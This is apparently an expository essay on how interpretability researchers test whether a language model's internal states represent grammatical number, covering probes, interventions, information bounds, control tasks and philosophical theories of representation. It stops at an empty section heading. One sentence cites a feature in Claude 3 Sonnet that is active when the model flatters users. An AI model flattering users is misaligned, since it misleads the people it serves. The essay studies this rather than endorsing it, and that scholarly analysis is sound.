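# Internal causal interpretability of language models: how to show that a model's representations carry the meanings attributed to them

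## What the claim says and why behaviour alone may not settle it

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. After the words "The man with the children", a good model gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, often say that the model gives "waves" the higher probability because it represents the subject of the sentence as singular. Causal interpretability is the part of the field that tests such explanations by changing the model's internal states and recording what happens to the output.

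The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this sentence as a hypothetical case and does not report a model's results on it. The plural noun "children" stands right before the verb, while the subject, "man", is three words further back. A program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly write "wave". According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), a model that gets agreement right by tracking the subject must recognise and store the subject's number, carry that information to the place where it predicts the verb, and there favour the matching verb form.

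### What there is to look at inside a model

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The man with the children" becomes five tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The small open model pythia-1b, which Yao and colleagues study, has 16 layers, and each activation is a list of 2,048 numbers.

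Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the arrangement as a set of parallel streams, called residual streams, one above each token. Each layer reads from the stream, processes what it reads and writes the result back. Components called attention heads move information from the stream above one token to the stream above another. Our sentence needs them because the number of the subject enters the model at "man", but a model that reads from left to right has to predict the verb from the stream above "children". *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) found this movement in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. It traced the encoding of subject number from the subject's position in the early layers to the verb's position in the late layers.

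For any layer a researcher studies, the layers above it form the downstream system, which computes the output from that layer's activation.

Philosophers of mind separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a model, the vehicle is a state or pattern of activations and the content is what it stands for, here the fact that the subject is singular. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, points out that the popular term "feature" conflates the two, since the same paper can use it for both a direction in the model's activations and a dog's snout in the picture. What a model represents and which part of it does the representing are separate questions, and a researcher can answer one well and the other badly.

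Harding adds that a single list of 2,048 numbers carries no information on its own, just as a flag signal means nothing without the code. The vehicle is the pattern of activations across many inputs, in which singular subjects produce one sort of activation and plural subjects another.

### Three assertions in one

"The model picks 'waves' because it represents the subject as singular" packs together three assertions, about presence, use and meaning.

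Presence is the weakest claim. It means only that the activations depend statistically on the grammatical number of the subject, so that someone who saw only the activations above "children" could guess, better than by chance, whether the text began with "the man" or "the men". Researchers usually check this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Very little follows from a probe's success. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough apparatus could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that in this thin sense a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They also distinguish information that would be useful from information in a usable format. The signals leaving the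 retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain must process them a good deal further before it can act on that information.

To say that the model uses the information is to say that the downstream system draws on it when computing the verb. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the gap between presence and use as a general problem for probing. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found such a gap in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They analysed the activations of a very small model, Pythia-70m, with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a short list of candidate features. Only some of the features they found on plural nouns affected the verb when altered, so the model carries some number information that it does not use to compute the verb.

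No amount of observation will tell the working features from the idle ones, because both vary with the number of the noun. One has to intervene, that is, set part of the activation to a different value and let the rest of the model run on. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, give the usual measure, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

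Here x is the input, "The man with the children", and m is a measure of the output, such as the log probability of "waves" minus that of "wave". The part of the model under study is z, which normally has the value z₁ on this input, and "do" means that the researcher has set it to z₂ instead. If z₂ is zero or an average over many sentences, the intervention is an ablation, which removes information. If z₂ is the value that z has when the model reads "The men with the children", it is an interchange intervention. If z supplies the verb's number, the interchange should make m negative, meaning that the model should prefer "wave" even though its input still begins with "The man".

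Even if it does, what the state means is still open. It might stand for "the subject is singular", "the first noun is singular" or "a singular verb comes next", and all three are true of our sentence. Baker and colleagues give a parallel from neuroscience. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, and the correlation alone does not determine which of these the cell represents. Correlation also leaves no room for error. Someone wearing glasses that flip the scene reaches left for a cup on the right, though their visual states carry exactly as much information about the cup as before. Calling this a misrepresentation requires an account of what the states are supposed to stand for, so Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of three criteria.

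Grammatical number provides a concrete example of the worry about meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov report separate features for "plural noun", for "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and for "generate a plural verb". When they removed such features from plural subjects, the model switched to singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had much less effect. They infer that the model marks plural and leaves singular unmarked, and they report similar results in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. If that is right, the explanation we started with is slightly wrong for these models. They would pick "waves" because nothing has marked the subject as plural, which is not quite the same as representing it as singular. A list of correct verbs would not have raised this question. The inference depends on the autoencoder having found the model's real units, and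 Solinsky and Pakhomov say that whether it has is a matter of human judgement.

### What understanding is, and how anyone could know of it

Section 2.6 of Stanford University's 2021 report on foundation models clearly states the idea that we might have to look inside a model to find out whether it understands language. "Foundation models" is the report's term for large models that learn by predicting parts of their own training data. The section first separates the metaphysical question of what it would be for a system to understand a language from the epistemological question of how we could find out that it does. People often confuse the two. The answer to the second question depends in part on the answer to the first, for which the report sets out three families of views.

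Internalism holds that understanding language means retrieving the right internal representations in response to words. An internalist wants to know whether "The man with the children waves at us" produces a structure inside the system that represents one man waving.

Referentialism holds that a system understands a language when it is in a position to know what would make sentences of that language true. Referentialists care about whether the system could tell that a sentence fits a given scene.

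Pragmatism holds that understanding is a disposition to use language in the right way, for instance to answer "one" when asked how many men are waving. On this view, understanding doesn't require any particular internal representations, and truth and reference are not fundamental.

Philosophers have long disputed all three views, which differ in what they imply about a model's internals. If internalism is true and a model understands, it contains representations to be found, and according to the Stanford report, a fairly robust kind of "internal/causal interpretability" is "at least strongly suggested". The report is right not to call this a guarantee, since the representations could exist in a form that nobody knows how to read. If pragmatism is true, a model's understanding guarantees nothing about its internal structure. A pragmatist may still be curious about the activations, but does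 not need them to judge whether the model understands.

For the pragmatist, testing is then a practical matter of choosing the right behaviours and sampling enough of them. For the internalist and the referentialist, the Stanford report gives two reasons why behavioural tests will always be imperfect evidence.

One reason behaviour alone may not settle the claim is that any test has gaps that let an unsophisticated system pass. Yao and colleagues followed models through training and found that at steps 256 and 512 the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was. Such a model prefers "waves" after "The man with the children", which is correct, but it isn't tracking the subject. Yao and colleagues catch this by scoring in pairs, so that a model must get both the singular and the plural version right. Up to step 512 no model managed even 2% of the pairs, but by step 2,000 the median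 over ten training runs of pythia-410m was 96.9%. Scoring in pairs closes that gap but leaves others. The rule "match the verb to the first noun" passes every test made of sentences built like "The man with the children waves", and is caught only if someone tests a sentence like "Behind the children the man waves". Millière and Buckner describe a similar case from 2023, when one researcher found GPT-3 about as good as nine-year-olds at standard stories about false beliefs, and another found that small changes to the stories made language models do much worse.

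The other reason is that a system might have the right internal representations and still fail the test. In 2021 the standard example was GPT-3, which could produce coherent text or nonsense depending on how one phrased the request. Linguists distinguish competence, the capacity behind correct use of a language, from performance, which is what someone produces on a given occasion and can suffer from tiredness, distraction and limited memory. When a person writes "The man with the children wave at us", most linguists put it down to performance. Models make the same sort of mistake. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reviews evidence that their agreement gets worse when another noun comes between subject and verb, and suggests that they may be using more specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule. In Yao and colleagues' study, pythia-1b's accuracy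 fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training, and the errors came on sentences where the intervening noun differed in number from the subject.

A model could score 94.8% because it lacks the rule, or because it has the rule but is sometimes misled by nearby nouns. Millière and Buckner think the distinction between competence and performance should apply to models as it does to people, so that neither success nor failure on a test settles whether a model has the competence. But they also warn that blaming errors on performance limits requires independent evidence, since otherwise any failure could be excused that way. The obvious place to look for that evidence is inside the model.

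### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to show that even a system that answered everything sensibly would leave room for doubt. A defender of behavioural tests could otherwise argue that all these gaps are found only in short tests.

Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Only finitely many strings of letters can be typed in an hour, so there are finitely many conversations that two people could type in that time. A large team of clever programmers goes through them all and records on tape those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines,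 and so on until the hour is up. The machine gives a sensible answer to whatever anyone types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers, who thought of each one in advance.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right answers does not count as intelligent. He does not require an intelligent system to work as people do, and he accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles.

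An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, and his own calculation supports it. If there are, say, 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the tape must store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one possible counterexample refutes a definition. Someone might then amend the definition to require that the system work without storing such a huge number of cases. Block's answer, which seems to me the best argument in the paper, is that the amended definition now refers to what happens inside the system, which is what he was arguing a definition of intelligence must do.

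Not everyone accepts the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A convinced pragmatist can also deny the intuition about the toaster.

No real language model is Block's machine, because no model could store the 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations that he calculates it would need. Millière and Buckner likewise hold that memorisation alone cannot account for the full range of what these models do. But the storage argument applies only to that full range, and a table that covers one narrow test can be tiny. The simplest set of sentences on which Yao and colleagues evaluate agreement has 32 pairs, and a short list of nouns with their verb forms would be enough to pass it. Claims about representations in language models nearly always concern small abilities, and the smaller the ability,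 the more likely it is that some simple method could produce it.

Similar behaviour can also come from different machinery in a real model. Yao and colleagues found that after pythia-1b had learned agreement, its scores stayed high for the rest of training while the components responsible kept changing. Two attention heads controlled the choice of verb early on, and a different head did so later. The set of neurons that mattered also shrank, until 18 neurons and one head could capture the main route by which number reached the verb. This difference is much milder than Block's contrast between a mind and a tape, because both versions of the model seem to carry the subject's number to the verb. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work on the same family of models, which found that the algorithm stayed stable while its components changed. The high scores therefore concealed a change in the components,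 but quite possibly no change in the content they represented.

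## Stating the claim so that it can fail

"The model represents number" is hard to refute as it stands. If an experimenter finds no trace of number at one layer, a defender of the claim can point to another layer. If the model picks the wrong verb, the defender can reply that the claim was never about sentences of that kind. To prevent this, a researcher can fix five things before running any experiment: the vehicle, the content, the task, the range of inputs and the downstream system that reads the vehicle. For pythia-1b the claim might then run as follows (layer 10 is only an example):

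> The activations at layer 10 above the last token before the verb represent whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural. Layers 11 to 16 use these activations to give the agreeing verb form the higher probability in present-tense English sentences with one prepositional phrase, either before the subject or between the subject and the verb.

| Part | In the example | A finding that would count against it |
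|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The pattern of activations at layer 10, above the last token before the verb | Number information appears at this position only in higher layers |
| Content | The number of the main clause's subject | The activations follow the first noun even when it is not the subject |
| Task | Giving the agreeing verb form the higher probability | Changing the activations alters the tense of the verb but not its number |
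| Range of inputs | Present-tense English sentences with one prepositional phrase, in either place | The pattern holds after "with the children" and breaks down after "near the children" |
| Downstream system | Layers 11 to 16, reading from this position | Those layers take the number straight from the stream above "man" instead |

The parts of the claim depend on one another. For example, the range has to include sentences like "Behind the children the man waves", because without them no result could favour "the subject is singular" over "the first noun is singular".

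Harding puts this in symbols. A model S turns an input s into an activation h(s) and then into an output S(s). The task D is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. In this notation the vehicle is

h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}

Her D therefore covers both the task and the range of inputs. It helps to distinguish the two, because a claim can remain true when one changes but not when the other does. A model might use the same activations to choose verbs in a much wider range of sentences, but not to answer a question about how many men are waving. To define the measure of goodness, the researcher must also decide in advance what counts as doing worse at agreement. A switch from "waves" to "waved" wouldn't count, because it changes only the tense.

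### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A claim about a representation should specify its content as precisely as its layer. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes representing a concept, such as *plural*, from representing a proposition, such as *the subject is plural*, which can be true or false. He distinguishes both from holding an attitude to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If a system represents the proposition that some group of people is unsuccessful, that proposition could be its estimate of how things are or its goal.

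Even subject-verb agreement takes more than individual concepts. "The man with the children" contains a singular noun and a plural one, so a model that reads it properly may well have both *singular* and *plural* active, and the choice of verb depends on which of them belongs to the subject. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues (2024) for recovering such combinations from a model that reads about a miniature world. One probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a "binding probe" identifies which name goes with which country, giving propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). He finds this suggestive but highly regimented.

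Attitudes, such as belief and intention, are even harder to attribute. Solinsky and Pakhomov use the labels "plural matrix subject" and "generate a plural verb". The first describes the sentence and the second describes what the model is about to do, which is roughly the difference between a belief and an intention. But the labels don't show that the model itself treats the two differently. Chalmers raises a similar doubt about a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters the user. People can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may mark a trait of the model without representing sycophancy.

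Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs from active judgements, which affects the choice of vehicle. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though the belief is not active. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode standing beliefs and its activations would encode active judgements. Our claim about layer 10 concerns an activation, so it covers only what the model represents while it processes a given sentence. The claim also doesn't imply that the model has a mind. Chalmers proposes "generalised" attitudes that even a thermostat can have, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

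### Harding's three criteria

Harding suggests that a pattern of activations h(D) represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about Z.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task D.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an individual activation h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s.

She illustrates them with an invented case. BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the activations carry information about parts of speech, and the downstream system uses that information and, on this sentence, processes a noun as though it were a verb. A model with no information about parts of speech might also reject the sentence, but it would not be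 misrepresenting anything.

The criteria come from the philosophy of cognitive science because the explanation of BERT's mistake needs the sense of "representation" that philosophers use there. In machine learning, the word often means any intermediate activation. Every model has representations in that sense, so the claim that a model has them cannot fail. The explanation needs a stronger sense because it implies that BERT's output for the sentence would have been different if it had represented "waltzes" as a noun. Harding takes conditions that philosophers widely accept for representations in this stronger sense and works out how to test them in language models. She leaves open the possibility that models have no such representations and that talk of them is an error.

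Harding calls her criteria building blocks for a theory of representation rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, because rival theories will fill them in differently. Suppose a model's lower layers work as they always have, but unfamiliar kinds of input produce an activation that causes errors in the layers above. Some theorists would call this a misrepresentation, while followers of the philosopher Karen Neander usually would not. Harding adds that interpretability researchers can still treat the criteria as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments.

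Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to two parts of this scheme, the first being that it ties a representation to a single task. A person's map of Toronto should help explain how they get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This objection is fair against a general theory, but the narrow claim is a safer place to start testing, and a researcher can widen it by adding tasks one at a time.

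Yetman also criticizes the misrepresentation criterion. A map that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who never leaves them, and an accurate map will reliably mislead someone who holds it the wrong way round. Yetman concludes that accuracy and inaccuracy alone explain neither success nor failure. This is right, but it weakens the criterion less than it seems to, since the criterion requires only that errors be possible, and the highway map does misrepresent the side streets. The view in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* seems more accurate. Chalmers treats the possibility of error as a condition on any adequate theory of content, but doubts that it helps to determine what a particular state represents.

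### What fixes the content

Harding's criteria apply once someone has proposed a content, but they leave open what makes a state stand for the number of the subject. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the questions that philosophers could help interpretability researchers answer. Philosophers have given several answers, and the choice between them affects what an experimenter has to show.

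According to informational theories such as Fred Dretske's, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. An experimenter who relies on such a theory has to show that the correlation holds across the stated range of inputs. The correlation should also not be a coincidence, and Harding takes a probe's success on sentences outside its training set as the sign that it isn't. Chalmers thinks informational theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy.

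Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea hold that what a state represents depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Shea counts a state as a representation when it carries correlational information that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", meaning a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. On these theories, a researcher needs both experiments on the trained model and evidence about training that the state is there because it carried this information. Saved copies of the model at successive training steps could provide such evidence.

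Suppose a model follows the first noun, so that after "Behind the children the man" it prefers "wave". Its state correlates with the number of the first noun across all such sentences, so on a correlational account it represents that number, and does so correctly. The state may be wrong on a functional account, because training favoured it for helping to predict verbs that agree with their subjects, and here it has led the model to treat a singular subject as plural. Even theorists of function could disagree about this case. According to Harding, Millikan emphasises the part of the system that consumes a representation and Neander the part that produces it, and on an account centred on the producing layers, the state might well represent the number of the first noun. A researcher who calls "wave" a misrepresentation of the subject is therefore already assuming a particular account of representation.

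Shea's theory raises a further question for language models because they are trained in stages. Harding observes that functions are in one respect easier to identify in a model than in an animal, because developers train the model to optimise an explicit objective. In pretraining, that objective is to predict text. Developers don't set agreement as a separate goal, but a model that gets verb agreement right predicts text better, so it is reasonable to say that pretraining stabilised agreement.

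Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a different objective, such as judging grammaticality. If the network comes to rely on its number information for those judgements, fine-tuning has given that information a second function. Prompting changes no weights. A model can still, in a sense, learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but Harding finds it unclear whether this counts as stabilising a behaviour. One could answer that the prompt creates no new function and that the model is using a general ability to continue patterns, which it acquired in pretraining. Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task. Anyone who rests a claim on Shea's theory can't do that, and should say which stage of training gave the state its function.

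**Role in reasoning.** Conceptual role semantics, associated with Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, derives a state's content from its role within the system. Harding notes that Piantadosi and Hill (2022) and Pavlick (2023) both consider it a natural framework for language models. On this theory, a state that means the subject is plural should influence more than the verb. It should also influence whether the model goes on to write "they" or "he", and "themselves" or "himself". A state that influenced only the verb would have the role of a state meaning that a plural verb comes next. Roles inside the model may be enough for grammatical number, which is a property of the text. For contents about the world outside the text, defenders of the theory have to add an account of reference or extend the roles beyond the model.

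**Shared structure.** A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks correspond to the distances between places. Yetman describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then tested it on colours from other parts. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were random. When they rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%.

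Yetman infers that the model had learned the structure of the colour space, but the evidence consists of outputs. To complete the case on this theory, someone would have to find activations whose distances match the distances between colours, and show that altering the distances between activations alters the model's answers. This approach is of very little use for English grammatical number, which has only two values, because any two different states mirror the difference between singular and plural.

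According to Chalmers, few philosophers now expect either information or use alone to determine content, and theories increasingly appeal to both. The sensible minimum for an experimenter is therefore to show both. Evidence about training, other inferences or structure matters to the extent that the claim relies on a theory that requires it.

### Can a meaning cause anything?

All this assumes that the model can pick "waves" because of what its state means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains the difficulty with an example of Dretske's. A vending machine accepts a quarter because of the coin's physical make-up. The coin is genuine because a United States mint produced it, but the machine would accept a good counterfeit just as readily. Layers 11 to 16 likewise multiply and add the 2,048 numbers they receive, and would compute the same verb whatever those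 numbers stood for. If content depends on how a state relates to inputs or to past training, it seems to make no causal difference to the verb. Yetman accepts that information itself "plays no causal role".

Dretske's solution is to distinguish triggering causes from structuring causes. The physical make-up of a state triggers the movement that follows. A structuring cause explains why a state of this kind causes a movement of that kind, which may be because learning recruited the state for this job on the basis of what it indicated. In a language model, the vector triggers the high probability of "waves". The upper layers respond to vectors like it with singular verbs because such vectors accompanied singular subjects throughout training, so the vector's content is a structuring cause.

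Critics reply that learning, too, is sensitive only to local features. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights using the activations and the word that came next, with no explicit reference to grammatical subjects. Still, the words that came next agreed with their subjects, and if they had not, gradient descent would have produced different weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske might appeal to this kind of dependence, if a counterfactual theory of causal relevance can be made to work. Researchers can test for the dependence in a language model by training a second copy on altered text.

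The other common complaint is that structuring causes belong to the past. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports the objection that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how content matters on each occasion, which is what people wanted to know. *Mental Contents in a World of Causes* argues against Dretske that contents can also be triggering causes. The complaint seems justified, though limited, because "The model picked 'waves' because it represents the subject as singular" is about one sentence, which the model processed after training had ended.

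Interventionists have an answer for the single occasion, because they hold that one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. Many different activations at layer 10 lead to "waves", so an explanation that cites one exact list of 2,048 numbers includes a lot of detail that makes no difference. Suppose the verb changes whenever an experimenter moves the activation from the singular pattern to the plural one, but stays the same under equally large changes that leave grammatical number alone. Then the difference that matters to the output is whether the pattern is singular or plural, rather than the exact list of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related defence of the causal relevance of content in people. According to this defence, someone's belief that there is water in front of her goes so reliably with some state of her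 brain that she would not have reached out without the belief.

This reply is limited because every such experiment changes the network's internal state along with what that state represents, so the experiments do not show that the meaning has a causal effect of its own. If someone relabelled the tokens so that the same inputs stood for moves in a game, the network would compute exactly as before, but its states would no longer be about grammatical subjects. The experiments do justify describing the cause in terms of grammatical number for a model that reads English.

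The philosopher Frances Egan thinks no such force is needed. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she argues that a theory of a cognitive capacity is complete once it gives the function the mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures involved, and the correlations between those structures and the normal environment. She calls content a "gloss", an informal description that theorists add for their own purposes, such as sorting the mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. Her example is a state in a frog that correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Theorists may choose "fly" if they are interested in the frog's place in its environment, "food" if they are interested in its survival, and "small dark moving thing" if they want to know how it catches prey. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that Shea's theory also needs such practical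 considerations to arrive at a definite content.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards and argues that content sometimes meets them. For content to explain anything, a change in content must change what the system does or how it does it, and something other than the researcher's convenience must determine what the content is. Heemskerk's example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition, in which the system's own ability to tell faces apart and decode them limits what its states can represent.

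A researcher who accepts Egan's metaphysics would still run nearly all the same experiments on a language model, because the vehicle, its correlations and its effects belong to Egan's theory proper. The disagreement affects the last step, choosing a label, and the evidence often constrains that choice. For example, testing the model on "Behind the children the man waves" shows whether a state tracks the subject or the first noun, regardless of the researcher's interests. But Harding allows that some properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that it is indeterminate which of them a model represents. Egan's view looks right in those cases, and the honest course is to report every content the tests haven't ruled out, even if one is more newsworthy.

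## Testing whether the information is present

The claim about layer 10 is false if the activations there carry no information about the subject's number. Researchers test whether the information is present with a probing experiment, which would go as follows on pythia-1b.

A researcher writes several thousand sentence openings within the stated range, such as "The man with the children" and "Behind the children the man", and labels each one singular or plural according to its subject. She runs the model on every opening and records the activation, a list of 2,048 numbers, at layer 10 for the last token. She then trains a probe on most of these activations and their labels, leaving the model unchanged. The probe takes in an activation and outputs a probability for each label, and training adjusts the probe to raise the probability of the correct label. The simplest kind of probe is linear: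 it multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Larger probes are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

Finally, she tests the probe on openings that were not in its training set. Some nouns should appear only in the test set, because if "man" is a subject in both sets, the probe can succeed by memorising that "man" is singular. To distinguish the subject's number from the first noun's, the two nouns should also differ in number about as often as they match, in both word orders.

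### Turning the probe's loss into bits

Harding measures the information that activations h carry about a property Z by their mutual information:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

H(Z) is the entropy of the property, which is how uncertain someone is about the label before seeing the activation. H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

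Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly, because that would take the true probability of each label given every possible activation. The probe supplies an estimate. Its loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

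probe loss = H(Z|h) + average KL(p‖q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, p. It is never negative, so the loss can't be smaller than H(Z|h), and therefore

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − probe loss

Suppose the probe for subject number has a loss of 0.2 bits on the test set, the same loss it would have if it always gave the correct label a probability of 87%. The activations then carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the subject's number. They may carry more, since a better probe might have a lower loss. For the same reason, a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent. If the loss is 1 bit, we learn only that the activations carry at least zero bits, which is always true.

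The bound applies to the loss over the whole range of inputs, which a test set only estimates, so the test set should be large. The bound also depends on the balance of the labels. If 90% of the subjects were singular, H(Z) would be only 0.47 bits, and a loss of 0.2 bits would establish at least 0.27 bits of information. Accuracy alone can be misleading because a probe that always outputs "singular", whatever the activations, would be right 90% of the time.

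Pimentel and colleagues applied the method to parts of speech in eleven languages. In their English data, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their probe on the multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 of those bits. A probe on vectors from fastText, a method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, had a loss of 0.39 bits. Nearly all the information the probe got from BERT was therefore available from the word alone.

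### How much of the work does the probe do?

Pimentel and colleagues also prove that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, assuming that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. This assumption is almost certainly true when activations are long lists of real numbers, and it means that someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The result is awkward for the whole method because it doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. It would also hold for a network that scrambled its input at random, as long as no two sentences produced the same activations.

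Information about the subject of a sentence can be present in this sense even if the model has not identified the subject, because a powerful enough probe could reconstruct "The man with the children" from the activation and identify the subject itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give two possible explanations for a high score: either the activations encode linguistic structure, or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the two explanations do not differ in terms of information, and that researchers should always use the best probe they can train.

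Pimentel and colleagues are right about the quantity of information. But the claim about layer 10 is that layers 11 to 16 use the subject's grammatical number, so it matters whether the number is in a form that a few layers could pick up. Success with a simple probe is better evidence of this than success with a powerful one. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is worth studying, but say it still needs a rigorous definition. The number of layers in the probe isn't an adequate measure, because even one hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. Without an agreed measure, researchers compare the probe's score with its score when the model can't be supplying the answer.

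### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's comparison, now standard, uses what they call a control task. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and an English corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition throughout. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

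| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of how ELMo encodes parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining a probe at the time, did not reliably help.

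Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags. Pimentel and colleagues object that preferring selective probes penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. English plurals support their objection, since speakers have to memorise irregular forms such as "children". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. The score on random labels therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so it isn't a pure measure of the probe's power.

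A control also tests for only the shortcut it was designed to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful hidden states from failed ones. These probes could do well by detecting a state's position in the text, because states at some positions succeed more often than others. The control probes are therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on the real labels beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

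In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels for a parity task had between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while those trained on the real labels had at least 99.97%.

### Untrained models

Another comparison probes for the same property in an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's initial word embeddings through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the output identified 96.3% of the parts of speech correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

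Hewitt and Liang argue that this is too pessimistic. The same probe did worse at predicting random tags from ELMo's second layer than from the random network, so its selectivity was higher on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on the random network (20.6). They infer that individual words are harder to identify in ELMo's second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something the model computed from context. This inference is plausible but indirect, and a harder property shows the effect of training more plainly. When probes had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, they scored 79.9% on the random network and 89.7% and 84.5% on ELMo's two layers.

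*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but this inference needs more caution because layers that had learned nothing had a selectivity of 20.6. The embeddings below those layers were trained and may well have already carried part-of-speech information, so a researcher who wants to attribute anything to layer 10 should say which parts of the comparison model are random. The same precaution is useful with interchange interventions.

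### Changing what the words mean

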